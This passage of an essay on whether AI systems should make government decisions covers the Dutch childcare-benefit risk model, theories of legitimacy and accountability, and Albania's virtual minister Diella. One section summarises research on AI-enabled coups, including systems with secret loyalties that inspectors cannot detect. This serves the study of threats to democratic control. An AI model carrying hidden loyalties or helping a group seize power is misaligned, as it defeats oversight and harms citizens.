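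The features for childcare benefit included income, benefit debts, the number of children, whether the applicant had a partner, and the distance between home and childcare. A small parental contribution to the fees often raised the score considerably, because staff had found more errors in such applications. Parents on low incomes receive the highest benefits, so a small contribution was probably also a proxy for poverty.

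One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and not being one raised the score. Van Huffelen said this was included because a criminal gang had recently claimed benefits in the names of Bulgarians, and because staff had the impression that applicants without Dutch nationality made more mistakes. Having a second nationality did not affect a Dutch citizen's score.

The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, confirmed this from the model's scorecards, which listed the features and their points. In its July 2020 report, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, it found that the department had unlawfully stored the second nationalities of Dutch citizens but had not used them in the model. It could prove that the model used the citizenship question from March 2016 to October 2018, though the tax office itself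 said this began in 2013. Staff removed the question from the childcare model because it no longer helped to predict errors.

The authority judged that using citizenship was discriminatory. Foreign nationals can be entitled to the benefit if they live in the Netherlands lawfully, so citizenship was a crude test of whether applicants met the legal requirements. The department could have checked whether applicants were Dutch, were EU citizens registered with a municipality, or had a valid residence permit. The authority did not find enough evidence of racial discrimination.

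A high score led to a manual check and did not itself cancel anyone's benefit. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens reports that staff manually checked the 100 applications with the highest scores. They saw neither the score nor the reason for the selection. They checked each application against the legal requirements and, if something looked wrong, asked the parent for documents. In the meantime, the department held back the first payment, sometimes for months, or the increase the parent had requested. If documents did not arrive, or the department failed to record them properly, it wrongly changed the benefit. Without the score and the reason for the selection, staff could not simply defer to the score, but they also could not tell a parent why the department had picked her application or notice that her nationality had counted against her.

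People without Dutch nationality, single parents and families with incomes below €20,000 were overrepresented among the 1,000 highest scores. Van Huffelen thought the high benefits paid to low-income families partly explained this, but she could not rule out bias. She also admitted that the department had evaluated the model's technical performance and financial yield without thinking enough about its purpose and overall results.

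The model was supposed to catch mistakes early, before parents built up large debts. It influenced whom officials checked, but the all-or-nothing recovery rules determined how much parents had to repay, and a small mistake often led to a large debt. Under milder rules, the model would still have discriminated, but mostly through extra checks and delays. The all-or-nothing rules could also have ruined parents whom officials chose to check without the model.

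The number of harmed families is less certain than Ramos and Stojmenova Duh's figure of 35,000 suggests. The 2020 inquiry referred only to a large group of parents, and van Huffelen's letter gave no number for the model. DutchNews.nl's *Tax office fined €2.7m for discriminating against dual national families* (2021) mentions thousands of families between 2004 and 2019, but that period began nine years before the model was introduced. Even a confirmed total for the scandal would therefore not show how many families the model harmed.

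The inquiry published its findings in December 2020, and the whole cabinet resigned the following month, as the Tweede Kamer's *Verklaring van de minister-president en verslag van de ondervragingscommissie Kinderopvangtoeslag* (2021) confirms. The inquiry's remit excluded risk profiles that used nationality, so the report that brought down the cabinet covered recovery rules, ministers and courts. The data protection authority later fined the tax office €2.75 million over the nationality data. It also fined the finance ministry €3.7 million for a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters, according to DutchNews.nl's *Tax office fined €3.7m for breaking privacy law with fraud suspect blacklist* (2022).

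A second inquiry did look at risk profiling. Its report, the Tweede Kamer's *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), concluded that the authorities had violated the rights to privacy and equal treatment, and warned that a similar scandal could happen again tomorrow. The data protection authority complained that "very little has changed" in its annual report for 2023, quoted in DutchNews.nl's *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024).

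### Human officials also discriminate

Defenders of automated advice can use the Dutch case too, because officials also discriminated without using the model. In January 2014 the benefits department followed up a tip that 120 to 150 people had filed false tax returns, which investigators had linked to a Ghanaian institution in Amsterdam. It pulled the records of all 6,047 Ghanaian nationals who had applied for childcare benefit and found no clear link between nationality and abuse. A month later it did the same with 363 Bulgarian applicants. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens called both searches discriminatory and extremely improper, and could not work out why suspicions about at most 150 people had led to a search of thousands.

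Senior decision-makers did little better. Van Dam (2020), who chaired the 2020 inquiry, said in *Toespraak Chris van Dam bij de presentatie van het verslag* that ministers and top officials had several opportunities to prevent, reduce or repair the harm. In effect, officials were pursuing a financial objective like one an AI system might be given. The 2024 inquiry found that budget cuts had led agencies to count on recovering wrongly paid benefits, which gave them a reason to look for more fraud even where there was none.

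This reply works against anyone who assumes that human decisions are safe, but it does not justify B, because the objections apply to any decision-maker who maximises a total. A minister who chooses B on instinct wrongs the residents just as much as one who takes it from a ranked list. The search of the Ghanaian records also showed that scale is not a clear difference between people and machines. If an automated system discriminated less than the officials it replaced, that would be a good reason to prefer it. But someone would have to measure this, and the Dutch authorities did not while their model was running.

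The same case also shows the risk of relying on hard constraints. In 2013, the deputy national ombudsman questioned the citizenship feature and warned that the risk rules could discriminate in practice. A ban on using nationality would have been easy to code then, but the department chose its own features and kept this one for another five years. Even with the ban, the model would have scored people on their income and their contribution to the fees.

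### Value choices presented as calculations

The last objection concerns the way an optimised policy settles a disagreement:

1. Citizens disagree about how much health, freedom and public money matter relative to each other, and no data can prove one side right.
2. An optimising system needs an answer to this question before it can rank anything.
3. If a government presents the ranking as a technical result, it decides the question for everyone without defending its answer.
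4. So people who would have answered differently lose their chance to object to the actual choice.

A minister who announces that "the model recommends B" presents two value judgements as medical findings: the price of a hospital admission and indifference to who bears the restrictions. This objection is much weaker when people share a goal. If everyone wants fewer infections at the same cost and with the same restrictions, finding the best way to achieve that is largely a technical problem.

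Supporters of optimisation reply that an explicit formula exposes value choices that people would otherwise hide. A minister who decides by instinct also gives hospital admissions a certain weight, perhaps without realising it. If the government publishes its formula, opponents can substitute their own weight and see whether the ranking changes.

The Dutch case gives this reply some support. The scorecards let the data protection authority prove that citizenship had raised people's scores. In July 2013 staff also ordered monthly counts of applications by nationality to look for signs of organised fraud. The employee responsible later deleted these queries, and the authority could not establish how long the counts had continued or what he had done with them. The written model left much better evidence than the human search, although its records were also incomplete because nobody had documented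 the training before March 2016.

A written formula is useful only to people who can see it. In July 2017 the tax office told the data protection authority that it did not use nationality to select applicants for extra checks, and it corrected this statement only in April 2019. Parliament received more than seventy documents about the model in November 2021, two years after the department stopped using it. Van Huffelen wrote that she could not share the model itself because the department could not simply turn it into readable documents.

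Publishing a formula also leaves some choices hidden. The Dutch model estimated the risk of errors, but its score did not include the harm to a family of waiting months for a payment. Readers of the scorecards would have had to notice that omission themselves.

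## Democratic authority and accountability as reasons to keep humans in charge

Designers can answer many of the objections to measure B by choosing better weights and adding the right limits. Even if the system then consistently chose better policies than ministers do, it might still lack the right to decide, because that right may depend on more than good results.

### The case for letting the better decider decide

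Elected politicians have a reason to plan only as far ahead as the next election. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief, but not for spending on preparation. They estimated that each dollar of preparation prevented about 15 dollars of later damage. An AI system that doesn't have to win elections could spend the money on preparation, such as building flood walls.

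Officials also have biases, as the Dutch search of Ghanaian parents' records showed. Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), discusses an argument by the legal scholar Tal Zarsky that automated profiling can protect minorities by reducing reliance on officials' intuition. Zarsky suspects that some people in the majority dislike automation because they can't rely on a machine to favour them. Danaher does not endorse the argument, because programmers can build their own biases into a system, but he accepts that careful design might reduce bias.

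In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz argued that one person normally has authority over another if the second would better follow the reasons that already apply to her by obeying the first than by judging for herself. For example, a hiker in fog should obey a mountain guide. By the same principle, an AI system whose rules helped citizens avoid infecting each other would seem to have authority over them without an election. However, Raz made an exception for matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly, and self-government may well be one of them.

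Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, applies this kind of reasoning to AI. A technocracy is a government in which technical experts choose the policies while politicians or the public set the overall direction. In Sætra's version, AI systems replace the experts:

1. A society should judge policies by its own fundamental moral values, and the first task of politics is to find out what these are.
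2. It should adopt the policies that do best by those values.
3. In certain areas of science, engineering and economic and social policy, AI is better than people at finding and carrying out such policies.
4. So AI should have the power to find and carry out policies in those areas.

AI's superiority is an assumption in Sætra's paper. He did not think the AI of 2020 could do the job, and he wrote that readers could treat his paper as void if no later system could. He asks them to imagine a magical decision box of unknown origin. People give it goals and constraints, and it returns policies. The box has beaten human experts in rigorous tests, and nobody has found a major error, but nobody can work out how it reaches its answers.

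A real society would struggle to run those tests. Developers can test a chess program over thousands of games, but a country that adopts one policy never sees what the alternatives would have done, and its citizens may disagree about whether the outcome was good.

### Sætra's replies to five objections

One of five objections Sætra considers to his argument is that people need to take part in politics to live well, an idea that goes back to Aristotle. He replies that most people take little part today, and that more might join in if politics dealt only with fundamental values, which are easier to discuss than tax schedules.

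A related objection is that people will not regard a government as legitimate if they have no part in it. Sætra notes that democracies already leave much of their policy to bureaucracies and experts. He also cites WeBuildAI, a project in which the people affected by a food-donation service helped design the algorithm that allocated its deliveries. The algorithm made the service more efficient, and participants thought the results were fairer. But Sætra treats the objection as a prediction about what people will accept. A government that controls the news, for instance, could win wide acceptance without having a right to rule, so his reply addresses only part of the problem.

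Another objection is that computers should not make decisions that affect people's lives, because they have no morality. Sætra answers that this would rule out even brake assistance in cars, and that power cannot morally corrupt a machine without morals. The comparison with brakes is weak because brake assistance helps carry out a driver's decision to stop, whereas a system that closes schools makes the decision itself, and for a whole country.

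Opacity worries Sætra less than it worries most critics. He argues that politicians often can't follow their economists' reasoning and judge a proposed tax system by what it is supposed to achieve. If AI makes decisions better than any person could, he would accept some loss of understanding. Danaher had already objected in other work that existing opacity is no excuse for adding more. Sætra answers that he is defending an improvement on current government, not an ideal one.

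The last objection is that nobody would be accountable for an AI system's decisions. Sætra suggests holding the system's makers responsible or creating a human council to supervise it. A court could make a software company pay for damage, but voters couldn't remove the company at the next election. The council is more promising, though its members would need to understand the system well enough to challenge its decisions. Sætra calls educating the population for this task a vital precondition.

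Sætra concludes that AI technocracy survives all five objections if people keep democratic control over society's basic goals and if there are ways to supervise the system, intervene and scale back its use. He wants strong supervision because giving power to AI also gives power to the companies that build it, most of which aim for profit. According to a University of Oslo page on one of his lectures, he also argues that anyone who values human involvement in politics may need to develop stronger arguments for it.

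### Who sets the goals

An independent central bank is probably the closest existing model for this division of labour. The British government sets an inflation target, and a committee at the Bank of England sets interest rates to meet it. Anyone can check inflation against the target, and parliament can question the committee's members or change the law.

Few policies have a simple target. Citizens who agree that health, freedom and careful use of public money are their fundamental values have still not decided how much avoiding a hospital admission is worth. If they make such judgments themselves, they are back to making policy in detail, and if the AI system makes them, it chooses many of the goals as well as the means. Sætra accepts that technical issues are also political, but his argument needs a clearer boundary between technical and political issues than most policies allow.

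A system could instead try to infer the goals from what citizens say. It would probably need several goals, because, as Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, any single goal greatly oversimplifies a society. Revel and Pénigaud (2025) compare several ways of inferring goals in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*. Opinion polls treat a small random sample as representative of the whole population. Platforms such as Pol.is collect statements from participants, ask others to rate them, and look for statements that appeal to people who otherwise disagree. Newer tools use language models to summarise what people write in their own words. Each method makes a different assumption about what makes a result representative, so two methods could reach different conclusions about what the same citizens want.

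Revel and Pénigaud argue that no one can settle which version is correct, because a collective will does not exist independently of the procedures people use to express it. They would use these summaries to help citizens reflect on their own views and find common ground, but not to make binding decisions. Elections also only approximate what people want, but voters can change their minds during a campaign and reverse the result at the next election. A system that simply acts on its latest estimate of their wishes might not allow this.

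In *Public Constitutional AI*, Abiri (2024) suggests that citizens write the goals for AI systems. He starts from Constitutional AI, a method developed by the AI company Anthropic, in which a model learns to follow a written list of principles. Abiri objects that a private company chose the principles, and proposes that each political community write its own through public hearings, citizens' assemblies and online consultations. Developers would have to train their most advanced models on the result.

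This would help with two problems that Abiri identifies. The principles would be open to public argument, which would make the system somewhat less opaque, and they would come from a particular community rather than a company's idea of universal values. But a published list of principles does not show how a model reached a particular decision. A principle such as "respect health and freedom" also does not settle how much weight to give a hospital admission. Abiri presents his proposal as a thought experiment that assumes the training works as its developers claim.

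### The threat of algocracy

Danaher worries more that people will gradually give up their understanding of how their governments work than that machines will seize power. He calls a system of government an algocracy when algorithms collect, organise and process the information behind its decisions, and so limit what people can do within it. A government can become an algocracy even if human officials still sign every decision.

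His argument depends on a mixed view of legitimacy, on which both results and procedures count. If only results counted, a court could torture witnesses to reach more accurate verdicts. If only procedures counted, a respectful process that regularly led to disaster would be legitimate. From this starting point he argues:

1. A legitimate way of making public decisions must let people take part in it and understand it.
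2. Growing reliance on algorithms leaves less room for participation and understanding.
3. So growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy.

Danaher fears that governments will adopt useful systems one at a time until they can't do without them, as workers can't in an Amazon warehouse. A traditional warehouse keeps books with books and toys with toys, so a worker can find things without help. Amazon's software puts each item wherever there is free space and records the location. This saves space and time. Workers understand why the system exists, but they can't find anything unless the software guides them.

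He argues that if the state is going to use force against citizens while treating them as moral equals, they must be able to examine and criticise the factors its systems use. They don't need to understand every line of code, in his view, but being told that a system accurately identifies likely tax evaders is not enough. Trade secrets, self-learning programs and the interaction of many programs written by different teams all make such scrutiny difficult.

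Danaher doubts that human review is a sufficient remedy. Reviewers can't properly review a system they can't interpret. If only specialists can interpret it, citizens and courts have to trust them, and rule by algorithm becomes rule by experts. He is also sceptical about giving every citizen an AI assistant to explain the government's systems. He discusses chess teams of people and computers, in which strong human players could be a disadvantage because they second-guessed the computer too often. Citizens might likewise be better off with an assistant but learn to defer to it.

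Even so, Danaher does not recommend dismantling these systems, because they can bring large benefits and may sometimes be fairer than officials. He concludes that governments may be giving up human control and understanding in return for those benefits.

One could reply to Danaher that few citizens understand their finance ministry's forecasts either. He answers that this dependence on experts is a compromise people should overcome if they can, and that algorithms may widen the gap in understanding. That is reasonable, but it makes his objection a matter of degree, and better technology could weaken it. A system that explained its decisions accurately and in plain language might leave citizens better informed than they are now. Its explanations would have to describe what actually produced each decision, and the reasons a language model gives may not.

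A resident of a restricted district might receive a perfect explanation of measure B and still have had no part in choosing it. The half of Danaher's argument about participation therefore holds even if systems become accurate and explainable.

### Knowing better and being in charge

Danaher modelled his argument on the American philosopher David Estlund's work on epistocracy, or rule by the wise. The case for epistocracy starts from two plausible claims, that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at identifying them, and concludes that those people should rule. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), Estlund was willing to grant both claims but rejected the conclusion. He called this inference the expert/boss fallacy, since knowing what another person ought to do does not give someone the right to command them. A doctor who knows that a patient should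 stop smoking, for example, has no right to lock up the patient's cigarettes.

Estlund thinks that a government must justify its power in a way that people with a wide range of reasonable views can accept. Reasonable people can disagree about who the political experts are. They may also suspect that a group chosen for its education has biases, even if nobody can say what they are. Sætra thinks that objections to privileged groups apply less to computers, which don't belong to a social class. But computers have makers and training data, and citizens can reasonably suspect biases in both.

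Estlund's objection holds even if the expert is right, so greater accuracy alone would not answer it. Better explanations would not answer it either, because people can understand a system's reasons and still reject its values. *Equity-Preserving Public Health Resource Allocation Using Multi-Objective Safe Reinforcement Learning*, which presents a system for allocating health resources in Thailand, claims that such systems can outperform traditional methods but adds that legitimacy also requires accountability, participation and a way to contest decisions.

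An AI system's long public record of good decisions might change what reasonable people can accept. If almost everyone came to trust a system on flood defences, for example, parliament might authorise it to decide where to build them. Estlund's argument would then be a weak objection to the arrangement, because the system's authority would come from parliament rather than from its knowledge. The law also limits such delegation.

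The republican tradition in political philosophy gives a reason to worry even about an authorised system. It holds that people are free only if nobody has uncontrolled power over them. Philip Pettit, who revived the idea in *Republicanism* (1997), used the example of a slave whose kindly master never interferes. The slave is still not free, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit applied this to the state, arguing that a government avoids dominating its citizens only if they share equally in controlling it and can effectively contest what it does.

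Applied to AI, the argument runs like this:

1. A government dominates its citizens if it has power over them that they do not control as equals.
2. A system can make excellent decisions without giving citizens any control over it.
3. So excellent decisions do not stop a government that rules through the system from dominating its citizens.

Some people choose a program's objective function, own the computers it runs on and decide when to update it. If citizens cannot control those people, they are in much the same position as a slave with a kindly master, even if the program itself has no will of its own and so can't be anyone's master. A company that has behaved well for twenty years could still change the objective function.

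Neither accuracy nor explanations remove this problem, although explanations make decisions easier to contest. Citizens could keep control without a human making every decision, through a parliament that sets a system's limits, hears challenges to its decisions and can switch it off. They would also need officials who could take over when parliament switched the system off. If software drafted every budget for ten years, for example, parliament might still have the legal right to reject one but have nobody left who could write a replacement.

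These arguments favour ministers only where voters can remove them. Ministers in the United Arab Emirates do not owe their positions to an election, so they have no more democratic mandate than the Cabinet AI Advisor. An Emirati citizen would need other reasons to prefer the ministers' judgement, such as having an identifiable person to hold responsible.

### Voters, ministers and systems

In a parliamentary democracy, voters elect a parliament, parliament supports a government, and civil servants work for its ministers. At each step, the people who hand over power can demand an explanation and take the power back. Tretter's *Opportunities and challenges of AI-systems in political decision-making contexts* applies the political scientist Kaare Strøm's account of this chain to AI. Voters delegate decisions to politicians, who then delegate part of this decision-making to an AI system. Tretter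 calls this a double delegation problem because it becomes less clear who is responsible for the result.

Suppose a minister adopts measure B on a system's advice, and it goes badly. When Parliament asks why she chose it, she replies that she followed the best advice available. The official who ran the system says he entered the correct data, and the supplier says the ministry chose the value of v. All three may be telling the truth. Parliament can dismiss the minister, but the advice will stay the same if her successor uses the same system.

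Parliament also needs to know whether the minister examined the advice or just accepted it. Tretter points out that this is hard for voters to tell. The minister has a reason not to examine the advice closely. If she rejects it and her own plan fails, people will ask why she overruled the system, but if she accepts it and it fails, she can share the blame. So a minister may almost always accept the advice, even when she is free to reject it.

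In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that keep learning can cause harm for which nobody is justly responsible. People normally hold someone responsible for a machine only if that person could control it and foresee what it would do, and neither the maker nor the operator of a learning machine meets both conditions. Matthias concluded that societies must either stop using such machines or face this gap.

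His conclusion applies more clearly to moral blame than to political accountability. The Dutch cabinet resigned over the childcare benefits scandal although no one had shown that every minister foresaw the harm. Ministers accept this responsibility when they take office, and a government can name the minister who will answer for a system before using it. That minister may not deserve blame for an unpredictable error, but can explain why the government used the system, what safeguards it had and how the state will compensate people.

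This solution can be unjust when the burden falls on someone with little power. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared such people to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. In an automated system, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and its makers.

One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, and the autopilot switched off. The pilots, suddenly in control, reacted wrongly. Public accounts focused on their mistakes, but Elish argued that automation had also left pilots with less practice at flying in such conditions.

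A junior official who approves hundreds of automated recommendations a day could easily end up in the same position. *Political ideology shapes support for the use of AI in policy-making* reports that clerks in Poland were supposed to revise a system's recommendations for allocating employment resources, but questioned fewer than 1% of them. Their signatures showed who had approved a recommendation, but not whether anyone had exercised judgement. It would be fairer to hold responsible the people who bought the system, set the clerks' workload and could have stopped using it.

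### A right to a human decision

A right to human approval may seem odd if that approval can be a mere formality. The American legal scholar Aziz Huq argued against a general right of this kind in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). He examined possible grounds for such a right against the state, such as the wish for accurate decisions, stated reasons and a chance to take part, and found that none justified a general right.

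People also make inaccurate decisions and give reasons that hide their real motives. A machine may decide more accurately, which is what a person who fears an inaccurate decision needs. Having an employee of the same organisation decide instead does little for someone who fears that algorithms give the state or large companies too much power. Huq tentatively suggested that the evidence better supports a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, which would also have to take account of values such as privacy and equality.

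In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), the legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argued that in a democracy, people who judge others should be open to being judged in the same way. A juror could one day be a defendant, and a minister who closes schools has to live in a country with fewer schools. A program would not be in that position, however accurate it became. This argument for human control is weaker where the decision-makers are unlikely ever to change places with the people affected, as when wealthy ministers set the rules for welfare payments.

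Another reply is that only a human can recognise that a rule doesn't fit a case and make an exception. The Dutch scandal is a warning against relying on humans to do so, since human officials applied the all-or-nothing rule and judges upheld it for years. A right to a human decision offers little protection unless the human has the time, knowledge and legal power to decide differently.

Huq's argument is also narrower than it may seem, because he was writing about decisions on individuals, such as prison sentences, where investigators can often compare a prediction with what happened later. A government can check a forecast of hospital admissions in the same way, but it cannot check the value it places on avoiding an admission, so a machine cannot be well calibrated on that value. One can agree with Huq that a welfare applicant has no general right to a human decision and still hold that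 the public as a whole is entitled to have elected people choose its policies.

### Officials who can refuse

Ministers and presidents depend on thousands of people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. In October 1973, President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate affair. Richardson resigned instead, and his deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused. The third in line, Robert Bork, carried out the order, but the refusals caused a public outcry, and Nixon resigned the following August.

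If software had handled the dismissal of the Watergate special prosecutor in 1973, President Nixon would not have needed anyone's cooperation. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein warned that AI systems could give a president the direct control described by unitary executive theory. According to that theory, the US constitution gives the president control over the whole executive branch. In practice, no president can supervise its millions of employees, who interpret their instructions, delay them and sometimes object.

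In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar considered an extreme case, in which a small group uses AI to seize power illegally. Until now, anyone attempting this has needed many soldiers and officials to cooperate. If AI systems could do the work of those soldiers and officials, a small group might not need their cooperation. Davidson and his co-authors identified three dangers: systems built to be loyal to one leader, systems with secret loyalties that inspectors can't detect, and a small group's exclusive access to the most capable systems. Their argument is about what future AI could make possible, and no such coup has happened.

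An unlawful order is more likely to meet a refusal if many people must carry it out. Suppose it needs 100 officials, each with a 5% chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that all of them obey is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, so at least one refusal is almost certain. If 100 copies of one program with the same 5% chance do the work and all respond in the same way, the chance of a refusal is still 5%. Real officials influence each other, so their choices are not fully independent. One refusal may not stop an order, but it can alert a court, a journalist or parliament.

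Officials who can resist unlawful orders can also obstruct lawful orders from an elected government. An official who quietly delays a policy because he dislikes it weakens the democratic accountability that human control is meant to protect. Resistance by officials is easier to defend as a safeguard when they refuse only clearly unlawful orders, and do so openly, so that a court can decide who is right.

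Designers might build systems that refuse unlawful orders too. A system that did so reliably could be a better safeguard than frightened or ambitious officials. But its refusals would depend on whoever controls its training and updates, and a leader who both controlled these and gave the orders could quickly remove the safeguard.

This argument concerns the officials who carry out decisions, whereas most of the others concern those who make them. A minister who personally approves every decision satisfies the demand for an elected, accountable decision-maker, but if software carries out whatever she approves, nobody below her can refuse an unlawful order. Protecting against such orders therefore requires people in the offices that carry out decisions as well as at the top.

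### What the public thinks

Public attitudes indicate whether people would accept an AI system's decisions, though not whether the system would have the right to make them. Starke and Lünich (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, tested this acceptance with an online experiment in April 2019. They recruited 572 people from a volunteer research panel and gave each a short text in German about the European Union's annual budget, with a chart of how the money was divided.

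The researchers changed only the description of who made the decision. In the version that 182 participants read, EU politicians decided alone, as they do now. In the version that 204 read, an AI system decided alone. The other 186 read that the system proposed the budget and politicians then passed it. Participants knew that the arrangements involving AI were hypothetical. They used five-point scales to rate how much influence people like them had, how fair and appropriate the process was, how well it would achieve the EU's goals, and whether they accepted the decision.

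The table gives the differences from the ratings for politicians alone.

| What participants rated | System proposes, politicians pass | System decides alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Citizens' influence | −0.26 | −0.49 |
| Fairness and appropriateness | no reliable difference | −0.35 |
| Achievement of goals | no reliable difference | −0.22 |
| Acceptance of the decision | no reliable difference | −0.35 |

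Participants rated the system alone below politicians on every measure, even though the budget was identical. Starke and Lünich had expected it to score higher than politicians on achieving goals and on acceptance. When politicians had the final word, participants were about as satisfied with the process and the result as when politicians decided alone, but they still thought citizens had less influence.

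These differences are all fairly small. Participants rated citizens' influence under the existing procedure at only 1.90 out of 5, so they did not see it as very democratic. The panel did not represent the general population, and almost 60% of the participants had a university-level education. The text also gave no evidence that the system made better decisions, so the experiment does not show how people would react to a system with a proven record. Opinions may also have changed since 2019, now that many people use AI themselves.

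In a 2019 survey that Starke and Lünich cite, 25% of Europeans were somewhat or totally in favour of letting an AI make important decisions about running their country. Some may have been expressing distrust of politicians more than confidence in AI. Support also varies with political ideology, as the title of *Political ideology shapes support for the use of AI in policy-making* indicates. If a government gave an AI system real power, the government's supporters and opponents might therefore disagree about the system as well as about policy.

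## Who may hold the legal power to decide

A government can act only through people and bodies to whom the law has given a power. If a statute allows the health secretary to close schools in an epidemic, the best epidemiologist in the country cannot close them, however much voters trust her judgement. Under the legal maxim *delegatus non potest delegare*, someone who holds a delegated power cannot pass it on. However, a statute can permit delegation, and courts often find that it does so without express words.

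A government could try to appoint an AI system to an office, or an existing office-holder could try to delegate a power to it. Albania's government appeared to attempt an appointment in 2025.

### Albania's virtual minister

Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped people use e-Albania, the state's online services portal. By September it had handled 972,000 interactions, and 36,000 documents carried its digital stamp, according to government figures in Java News' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*.

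On 11 September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that the AI system Diella would become Albania's minister of state for artificial intelligence, in charge of public procurement, the government's buying of goods and services. According to Periskopi's *“Reuters” writes for Edi Rama's special minister*, he promised that it would manage and award every public tender. Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2025) dismissed the appointment as marketing, since Albania's constitution requires ministers to be human.

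The legal documents were worded more cautiously than the announcement. A presidential decree of 12 September appointed Rama prime minister, and another of 15 September appointed his cabinet. Both also made the prime minister responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister.

When the new government came before parliament on 18 September, Rama told members that the decree made Diella part of his responsibilities, so Diella could address them only during his speaking time (Koha, *“Diella” speaks in the Assembly*). Parliament then watched a recorded speech by an avatar in traditional dress. According to the translation in WBUR's *The world has its first AI government official* (2025), the avatar acknowledged that it had no citizenship, but claimed that it also had no ambitions or personal interests. Opposition members shouted and banged on their desks, and the speaker suspended the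 debate after 25 minutes.

### What the Constitutional Court decided

Thirty-nine members of the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to annul the parts of the decrees that mentioned Diella. They argued that the president had exceeded his powers by creating a new ministerial structure and giving the prime minister responsibilities that neither the constitution nor any statute provided for. They also argued that Diella did not meet the constitutional conditions for becoming a minister.

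The court rejected the request by a majority on 8 October 2026 and published its full reasons on 9 November. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) gives the most detailed account of those reasons.

The court can review general rules in the abstract, but it held that these provisions did not qualify because they addressed only the prime minister and did not by themselves create new powers or institutions. The court can also settle disputes over which institution holds a power, but the applicants lacked standing, the right to bring such a case, because they had not identified any power of their own that the decrees infringed. It can also check whether an office-holder is eligible for office, but it found that there was no office-holder whose eligibility it could review.

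The court described Diella as a program that has no legal personality, cannot act independently, and is used to process procurement data faster. The decrees had not made it a member of the cabinet. According to the passages quoted in *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), it was not a ministry either, because it had no organisation, property or legal responsibility of its own.

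The decrees remain in force, but the court did not decide whether the appointment was constitutional. The Bosnian broadcaster ATV noted this when the ruling came out, and the full reasons confirm that the court did not examine the merits. The headline of 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026) claims that creating the platform lies within the prime minister's powers, but the article reports no such finding.

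The challenge failed partly because Diella held no legal office, so there was no real minister whose eligibility the court could test. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. They would have examined the merits and struck the provisions down, on the grounds that a minister must be a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility for decisions. In their view, presenting a program as a minister conflicted with the laws on how the government is organised, and so was more than a matter of image.

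Another judge agreed with the result but thought the majority should have stopped once it found that the decrees were not general rules. He argued that the applicants had not asked for a ruling on the other kinds of case, and that the court's conclusions about them might make it harder to bring those cases later.

The court also limited how public bodies may use AI. According to the summary of the ruling in Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026), a technological tool cannot "create, expand, transfer or replace public powers". Whoever holds a power by law remains responsible for what they do with AI and may not use the technology as an excuse. Public bodies need a clear legal basis for using AI, especially where its output may affect people's rights. They also need human oversight and a way to suspend the system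 if someone may have tampered with its data.

The court did not need these remarks to reject the request, so it's unclear how strictly later judges will apply them. The remarks would probably matter if a ministry let Diella pick the winner of a tender. A losing company could then argue that nobody with the power to award the contract had awarded it.

An earlier case shows why the dissenters insisted on a natural person. An anti-corruption court had suspended Belinda Balluku, the deputy prime minister and infrastructure minister, and Rama challenged this. In February 2026 the constitutional judges split four to four, so his challenge failed and the suspension took effect again. Noa.al's *Zbardhet arsyetimi i Gjykatës Kushtetuese* (2026) reports that all the judges nevertheless agreed that ministers are subject to the law and that courts can hold them responsible for breaking it. A court can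 order officials to switch off a program, but doing so does not hold anyone responsible.

### Diella's first year

In September 2026, a year after the announcement, the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network found that Diella's role in public tenders was still unclear, according to a news agency report in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color. The head of Albania's procurement agency told the network that the project was still in development and that its team had only just finished drafting the technical specifications. There is therefore no evidence yet from Albania on whether such a system reduces corruption.

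Rama's promise has also become more modest. MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* reports that the government will not leave procurement to Diella alone. ABC Color reports that nobody ever named a specific person as legally responsible for Diella's decisions. The decrees put Rama in charge of running the system, which is different from having the legal power to award a particular contract.

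Albanian ministers can delegate powers of this kind through an ordinary order. The official gazette, Fletorja Zyrtare (2026), lists an order of 7 January 2026 in which the finance minister delegated the powers of the head of a contracting authority, a public body that awards contracts. A bidder can use such an order to check who has the power to sign.

Meanwhile, prosecutors were investigating the National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI), which built and runs Diella. In December 2025 they obtained measures against eight people, including the agency's director and deputy director, according to Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025). Prosecutors allege that senior officials rigged tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that prosecutors have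 charged the director, the deputy director and two owners of technology companies, but had not indicted any of them by mid-August 2026.

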